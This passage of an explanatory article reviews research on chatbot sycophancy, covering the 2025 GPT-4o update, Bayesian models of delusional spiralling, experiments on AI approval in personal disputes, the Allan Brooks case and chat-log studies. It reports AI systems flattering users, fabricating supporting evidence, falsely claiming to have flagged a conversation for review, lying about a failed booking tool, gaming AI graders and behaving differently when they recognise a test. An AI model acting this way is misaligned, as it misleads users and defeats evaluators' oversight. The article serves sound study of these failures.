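The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real people reward bad advice. It does show that even a small minority of such people could affect how a chatbot treats them. The chatbots were small by current standards, but the researchers found the same pattern in a model about three times as large.

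### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later had trouble with user ratings in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

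An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account explained that developers train a model on several reward signals at once, such as whether its answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not publish separate tests of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

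Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company released the update because of the trial users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

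The user trial was a weak check on this problem because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. If users like a flattering answer, it will earn a higher reward in training and a better result in the trial. The testers judged the model by how they thought it ought to behave, which gave them a chance to notice what the ratings had missed.

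By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may filter out answers people soon regret, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and people can stay satisfied with bad advice if they never find out it was bad.

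### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now report some tests of sycophancy and honesty in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy and hallucination were "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly. A model that agrees less isn't necessarily more accurate, so measuring both kinds of failure is useful.

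Scores have risen on some honesty tests but not others. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% for honesty about questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for the best earlier model. On a test of honesty under pressure, it scored 95.4%, the same as the previous best.

The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model deceives users about its coding work and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The simulated booking assistant had learned to lie in a similar situation, when its booking tool failed. None of the chapter's headings mentions sycophancy, although OpenAI may measure it as part of another test.

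A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its models in simulated conversations. After examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that in 43% of these conversations the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post points out that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. If models behave better during tests, a model with a low sycophancy score may still be sycophantic in ordinary conversations.

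### Whether training on approval can be fixed

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy results from how preference training works and is "not a fixable bug". An evaluator weighs many things when choosing the better answer, but the training data record only the choice. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that tends to accompany answers people like, so the reward model learns to favour it. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they contain the same bias. In the wing example, 10,000 evaluators with the same mix of knowledge would still prefer the false story by 56% to 44%.

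But the developer could change the mix of evaluators. The correct answer would win if 38% of them could recognize it, and the developer could raise the share who do by hiring physicists or giving evaluators more time and better references. The reading model also improved from 49% to 72% through training against a reward model built from human preferences, once both models could see the passage. This suggests that training on approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. The bias seems to depend on what the evaluators know and want, and developers have some control over both.

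Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of this form keeps agreement from rising above its original level while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. If the passenger had suggested the false story about wings, a penalty of 0.24 would cancel the story's advantage, and the chatbot would still give that story half the time, as it did before training. Earlier researchers had found that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy, but nobody has measured whether this smaller correction preserves more of training's benefits. The penalty also requires someone to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model may express only through what it emphasizes.

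OpenAI's experience supports part of each view. Its main reward signal had kept sycophancy under control, so the problem was manageable, but a few changes that each looked like an improvement brought it back. A developer that trains on approval would have to check for sycophancy after every update.

Replacing human judges with AI models avoids some human biases, but training still rewards a model for pleasing the judge. Williams and colleagues expect models to exploit the weaknesses of AI judges too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but such training could be expected to produce that behaviour.

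Developers can avoid much of the problem where they can check answers automatically, as with mathematics problems and programs that have thorough tests. It is harder to avoid with explanations. When the reading model was rewarded only for correct answers, it chose the right answer more often, but its arguments for that answer were still poor. Training it to explain well would require someone to judge its explanations, and a judge who found the false account of the wing clear and convincing would reward that account.

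## Experiments on chatbots that agree with their users

Preference training can make a chatbot more likely to agree with its users, and a chatbot can agree without saying anything false. For example, if someone suspects that a colleague dislikes them, the chatbot may mention only the signs that fit this suspicion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue mathematically that such selective support can make people more confident in a mistaken belief even if they reason perfectly. They then test this argument with a guessing game.

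### Why fitting examples teach a group nothing

The argument concerns a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The user gives a probability to each of several possible explanations and tells the chatbot one of the explanations, and the chatbot replies with an example. An unbiased chatbot takes its examples from the world as it is, so after many examples the user favours the explanation closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's explanation were correct, but the user doesn't know this and counts each one as independent evidence.

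Suppose people have to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and only two rules are possible. The true, wide rule allows any three even numbers, and the false, narrow rule allows only even numbers that go up by two. Suppose also that one in five examples under the wide rule goes up by two, while every example under the narrow rule does. A hundred users each think the narrow rule is 60% likely. Batista and Griffiths assume that a person's chance of naming an explanation equals how likely they think it is, so 60 users name the narrow rule and 40 name the wide one.

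The sycophantic chatbot shows the 60 users an example such as 8-10-12. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the narrow rule rises from 60% to 88%:

0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88

The other 40 users get examples of the wide rule. Eight of them happen to see numbers that go up by two, and they also end at 88%. The remaining 32 see something like 10-2-48, which breaks the narrow rule, so they reject that rule.

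| Chatbot | Users now 88% sure of the false rule | Users who have rejected it | Average belief in the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 68 | 32 | 60% |
| Unbiased | 20 | 80 | 18% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, the average belief in the false rule stays at 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any set of explanations and any number of examples. This is because the chatbot takes its examples from the users' own beliefs, so the group sees each kind of example just as often as its members expected. Individual users still grow more certain. Those who keep naming the narrow rule go from 60% to 88%, then to 97% and 99% after two more examples.

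The average stays the same only because some users name the explanation they think less likely. If all 100 named the one they think more likely, they would all see numbers that go up by two, and average belief in the false rule would rise to 88%. A group that favours a wrong explanation could therefore come to believe it more strongly.

### The guessing game

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the game in 1960. His participants proposed their own sets of numbers to test, and mostly chose sets that fitted their guess. This is often a sensible way to search, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every set that fits the guess also fits the rule.

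In Batista and Griffiths' version, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the numbers. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The 557 participants, recruited online, all started with 2-4-6 and played three rounds. In each round, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Five groups used chatbots with different instructions.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
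|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Gave even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about which numbers to give | 11.8% |
| Gave even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions (the default) | 5.9% |

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw fitting examples and by 5.4 points among those with the default chatbot, although over 90% of both groups ended with a wrong answer. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with contradicting examples and by 56.8 points with random ones. About 70% of the random group also failed to find the rule, but they were much less likely to think they had.

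Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would find the rule less often with fitting examples than with contradicting ones. They did, at 8.4% against 14.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. The default chatbot also did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference was only just significant in a test for differences in the predicted direction. The gap between the default chatbot and the random examples is far too large to be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison, but it matches their theory most closely, because the theory contrasts examples chosen to please the user with examples chosen without regard to the user.

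Examples that contradict a person's guess may help less than random examples because they can still fit a similar wrong guess. If someone guesses "goes up by two", the chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still rises in equal steps. The person could then guess "goes up in equal steps", which is also too narrow.

In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting examples. People whose guesses kept failing may have been more inclined to give up. The difference in dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if all the dropouts in the random group had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. If their confidence had not changed, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

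The results suggest that the choice of examples did more harm than flattery did. People whose chatbot praised them found the rule twice as often as people with the default chatbot, but success rates were so low that the difference may mean little. The praising chatbot also chose its own numbers, so the two chatbots may have differed in their examples as well as their tone. To isolate the effect of praise, a study could show everyone the same numbers and vary only the praise.

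It is also unclear why the default chatbot gave such unhelpful examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned to agree from preference training, or treated each guess as a request for supporting examples. The game was abstract and took about five minutes, and people had nothing at stake in the answer. They may hold on to political or personal beliefs more firmly, or welcome agreement about them more.

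### One-sided facts and validation

Experiments on politics come closer to separating the effects of evidence from those of flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. People held more extreme views, and were more certain of them, after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged them reduced both extremity and certainty.

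Of the two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. This fits the guessing game, in which praise did not seem to be the main problem. People who look out for compliments may therefore miss the one-sided facts that are changing their minds.

Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them when given the option. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though the chatbot had given them no new reason to do so.

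The political results don't show that people's beliefs became less accurate, because a more extreme view can be correct. A chatbot that offers only facts against the user's position is as selective as one that offers only facts supporting it. Both chatbots were therefore biased, but participants saw bias only in the one that always challenged them.

### Long conversations with ideal reasoners

A small bias in each reply can build up over a long conversation, because the user's next message reflects what the chatbot has already told them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In delusional spiralling, long chatbot conversations leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

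Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, which in the simulation is that vaccines are safe, and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
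3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to the user.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the evidence at random and reported it truthfully.

In some rounds, the chatbot behaves as the user assumes. In the rest, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making something up if necessary. The researchers varied the share of these sycophantic rounds from 0% to 100%. At each level, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

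With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became sure of the falsehood. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user would have to receive 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, which has a chance below 1%. With a completely sycophantic chatbot, half the users became sure of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. Even when only 10% of the rounds were sycophantic, users became sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm, so agreeing with the user adds to the harm done by false information.

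### Telling only the truth, and warning users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. In one, the chatbot could choose between the two pieces of evidence but could not make anything up. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more common when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

To see how true statements can have this effect, suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in every round. When the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can find support for it unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth. That happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so 64% of its reports are misleading, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. When the user voices the true opinion, only 16% are misleading. An undecided user voices each opinion half the time, so 40% of the reports are misleading, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, over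 half the reports are misleading, and the conversation tends to make the user more sure of it. A chance run of misleading reports early on can be enough to start this.

The other remedy was to warn users. The warned users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to estimate how often theirs was being sycophantic as they went along. They fell into spirals much less often. When between 10% and 50% of the rounds were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, spirals became less common again because warned users quickly noticed the constant agreement and stopped relying on the chatbot.

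The remedies partly worked against each other when combined. Warned users were more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that gave only true information than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that made-up support is easier to notice than a biased selection of true facts. A developer that stopped its chatbot from inventing evidence might therefore make the remaining bias harder for users to detect.

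Chandra and colleagues argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people will be too. But the perfect reasoners in their simulation hear about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose a truthful chatbot is sycophantic in 60% of rounds, the middle of the 50% to 70% range that the researchers take from earlier tests of models. If the user is already convinced of the falsehood, about 54% of the chatbot's reports will be misleading, but one impartially chosen headline per round is enough for the evidence as a whole to pull the user back towards the truth on average. If the chatbot makes things up, 76% of its reports will be misleading, and the user will need at least three such headlines per round. The simulation therefore leaves out a protection that people have when they get information elsewhere, but not when they rely mainly on one chatbot.

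### How often chatbots take the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels and personal decisions, which may have no correct answer to check the reply against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests. They used 3,027 general requests for advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had answered, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents.

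Their main measure, the action endorsement rate, counts only replies that take a clear position:

endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action ÷ (replies that endorse it + replies that explicitly don't)

The paper says that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as "49 percent more likely than a human", which suggests a relative increase, but the paper's figures show that the difference is in percentage points. On the general requests for advice, humans endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%.

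Most replies took no clear position, however, and the endorsement rate leaves these out. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper gives enough detail to put them back:

| Replies to general requests for advice | Endorsed the action | Explicitly didn't endorse it | Took no clear position | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

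Models endorsed the user's action in a quarter of their replies, twice as often as humans did. The difference was even larger for replies that explicitly withheld approval, which made up about one in five of the humans' replies and about one in thirty of the models'.

On the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the person asking in 51% of cases. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had selected posts on which the forum's verdict went against that person. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The 51% figure alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, since a model that chose between the two verdicts at random would side with the person about half the time. To tell bias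 from poor judgment, one would also need to know how often the models condemned people whom the forum had cleared.

The average endorsement rate for the statements about harmful actions was 47%, with individual models ranging from 22% to 71%. GPT-5 took a clear position in only 8% of its replies, and it endorsed the action in 57% of those. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the newest models tested are now more than a year old.

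### Advice about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people on how approval from AI affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The forum had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an AI-written reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

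The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and all the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (real conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
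| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' willingness to repair the relationship covered apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing their behaviour. The effects on conviction and willingness to repair were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

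The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, informal style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but it influenced both groups about equally. Telling people that a reply comes from an AI may therefore lower their trust in it without making them less influenced by the AI's approval.

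The adviser's approval had a stronger effect on people who considered it more objective. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, possibly in part because the chatbots rarely said outright that users were right and tended to express agreement in neutral, academic language. In contrast, participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw bias in the chatbots that challenged them. People may be quicker to suspect bias in an argument about politics than in advice about a quarrel.

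The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison. In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People rated how right they were at about 5.2 after talking to the approving chatbot and about 4.2 after the disapproving one. The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from approval raising the ratings and how much from criticism lowering them. It had no neutral chatbot, partly because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

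The approving chatbot was more realistic than the critical one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions roughly as often as the approving chatbot did. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of what might change if a typical chatbot of 2025 became openly critical, but less of an idea of what would happen if it became balanced.

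It is also harder to say who was mistaken in the third experiment, because participants recalled conflicts in which either side might have had a point, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants may have been right to feel justified, and some who talked to the critical chatbot may have planned apologies they didn't owe. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately after a single exchange, so they can't show whether anyone made amends or how repeated exposure would affect people.

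### What to compare a chatbot with

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter about these findings. Meng accepts that approval from a chatbot affected people's intentions, but questions the human standard the chatbots were compared with. According to Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), which quotes the letter, Meng points out that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent ordinary social life, in which people also flatter one another. For example, a friend who hears about the rubbish in the park may well be kinder than a stranger on Reddit.

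Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right group of humans to compare a chatbot with depends on what people want from it, which may be anything from an assistant to a neutral outside opinion. No single group fits all of these roles. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute because many people see AI as neutral and objective, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They don't know whether friends and relatives would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

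This reply is convincing for people who want an independent opinion, because they can learn something from approval only if the adviser would have disapproved had they behaved badly. Suppose half of the people who ask about a dispute are in the right, and a chatbot approves of 95% of them. Suppose it also approves of 51% of the people in the wrong, the models' rate on the Reddit posts. Only 65% of the people it approved of would be in the right. Its disapproval would be much more informative, since about 91% of the people it criticized would be in the wrong. A friend who approved of everyone would be no use as a judge, but most people know this about their friends and don't take their support as evidence of being in the right.

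Meng also warns that less sycophantic chatbots may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives this concern some support. In the study, 877 people read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. People who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. But excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Readers of someone else's conversation may also be less susceptible to flattery than the person receiving it.

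Developers may not always have to choose between empathy and accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the warmth of the chatbot's tone did not change how right people felt. In the political experiments, validation mainly affected people's enjoyment, while one-sided facts changed their views. A chatbot could tell someone that their anger is understandable and still describe how the quarrel might have looked to the other person. In the conversations about real conflicts, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

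## False discoveries in long conversations and how common they are

People in the experiments on agreeable chatbots usually talked to one for a few minutes, but in May 2025 a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 19 days and came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times reported the case that August, and the OECD recorded it as an AI incident in *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the conversation almost day by day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript of more than a million words, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his findings.

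### From pi to a new mathematics

Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked what mathematicians are really finding when they calculate more of its digits. ChatGPT called this a brilliant question. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and wondered whether numbers might change over time. After 36 messages, the chatbot told him that he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper.

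Brooks had doubts from the start. He asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Futurism reports that he asked more than 50 times for an honest opinion of his ideas. On 13 May, he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in some kind of role play. It said no and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real".

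These were sensible questions, but a chatbot inclined to agree would have reassured him whether or not the theory was sound. He also looked for evidence beyond its opinion, and several things seemed to provide it:

- ChatGPT suggested testing the theory, which it named chronoarithmics, on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about fitting the most valuable items into a limited space. It guided Brooks through running computer code that he couldn't understand. It later claimed that the two of them had broken modern encryption.
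- Four old friends were enthusiastic, but they were going by screenshots of the conversation.
- At the chatbot's urging, Brooks warned security agencies and cryptography experts. Only one expert replied, sending some puzzles to solve and then falling silent. ChatGPT told Brooks that a security agency was now probably watching him, so he could take the silence as a sign that the discovery mattered.
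- Brooks described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini. It replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein.

Gemini's answer addressed how important the theory would be if it were true, so it was not evidence that the theory was true. The code was not a reliable test either, because Brooks relied on ChatGPT to interpret the results and had no ground truth to check them against. When his brother told him that he seemed to have delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT gave a long explanation of why the brother was wrong.

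### The second opinion

On 24 May, Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini and asked, more neutrally, how likely such a framework was to be wrong if someone had developed it with a chatbot's help. Gemini replied that the chance of a real discovery was close to 0% and that the chatbot was probably mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks spent the next half hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, but then replied that none of it was real.

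Gemini may have answered differently because Brooks had stopped asking a leading question, or because the new chat contained none of the earlier enthusiasm. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Brooks couldn't check either chatbot's mathematics, but for the first time he had two conflicting answers to compare.

ChatGPT's confession was as unreliable as its praise. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. Although ChatGPT had no such ability, the claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether this had changed. Adler also found that OpenAI had software able to detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but that nothing acted on the signal. Brooks wrote to the company's support staff, who mostly sent generic replies, including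 advice about personalization settings, though one reply acknowledged a "critical failure" in the company's safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and now encourages breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so that version cannot explain the praise. Milton points instead to a memory feature, expanded in April, that let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so he has a stake in how people see the case, but the transcript shows what he and the chatbot wrote.

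### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, drew up 28 codes for user or chatbot behavior, and had a Gemini model decide which applied to each message. On a test sample, its decisions matched those of most human raters 78% of the time.

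Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

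Moore and colleagues say in one part of their paper that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because they include summaries of what the user had just said, which a good listener might also give. These summaries made up 36% of the chatbots' messages.

The study has no comparison group of ordinary long conversations, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots flatter people with delusions more than other users. It is also unclear what causes what. For example, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people engaged, or people who are already engaged may be more likely to talk that way.

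### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of the messages to try to work out who was influencing whom. They tested whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from either of them more likely. The 19 participants seem to be the same people in both studies, so the studies are not independent.

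In the model, each delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages will endorse a delusion. A push of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The push fades over the following turns, and its half-life is the number of turns it takes to fall by half. The third column below is calculated from the first two. The last column gives the average combined push from all earlier messages, which depends on how often each side wrote delusional messages.

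| Direction of influence | Initial push | Half-life in turns | Push left after three turns | Average combined push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies was the largest on average, and it kept delusions going over long stretches of conversation. This is plausible because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier claims. It would also help explain why Brooks got a better answer in a new chat. Adler recommends that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones.

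Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, as if users alone drove the delusions. Without it, the model fitted the data much worse. The standard statistic for this comparison was 2,988, while chance alone would seldom produce a value above 8.

This evidence about timing does not prove cause. If a user was becoming manic, for instance, both sides might write more delusional messages as the days passed, and the chatbot's messages would predict the user's without causing them. The labels could also create a false connection, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look delusional too. About a third of the user messages that the model labelled as delusional were not, according to most human raters.

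### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Logs from people who came forward because of harm can't show how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. They explain its three kinds with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

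- **Reality distortion potential** means that the conversation could give the person false beliefs. The AI might lead them to think the area is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** arises when the person leaves moral judgments to the AI. Someone who cares about the forest might come under pressure to put economic needs first.
- **Action distortion potential** arises when the person leaves actions that involve their values to the AI. They might be short of time and ask it to write a public comment, which then misstates their position.

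A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe for each kind. Severe reality distortion potential, meaning that Claude had confirmed delusional beliefs or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings were rarer for the other two kinds.

Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, as were about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations.

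In conversations rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, Claude most often encouraged a belief the user already held, and rarely invented facts. These beliefs were usually about other people's thoughts and feelings. For example, a chatbot might declare that someone's partner was clearly a narcissist. So people seem much more likely to get a false sense of understanding another person than to make a false discovery in mathematics. Unlike Brooks, who kept trying to test his beliefs, users in these conversations rarely tested theirs.

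### How far to trust the rates

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for harm to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates an opportunity for harm even if the doctor never misuses it. They also searched for signs of actual harm, and found people who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships, and most still held the belief at the end of the chat. Another 0.018% contained signs of distorted action, often from users who had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted sending it.

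The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because people may realize their mistake later or never mention it to Claude. They also judged each conversation separately, so a belief that grew over many short chats could look harmless in each one.

But classification errors could also make the rates too high. Claude's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that includes cases where Claude chose "severe" and the person chose "moderate". Even a low error rate matters when severe ratings are so rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, there would be about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, and the reported rate of 0.076% corresponds to only about 1,140 conversations in total.

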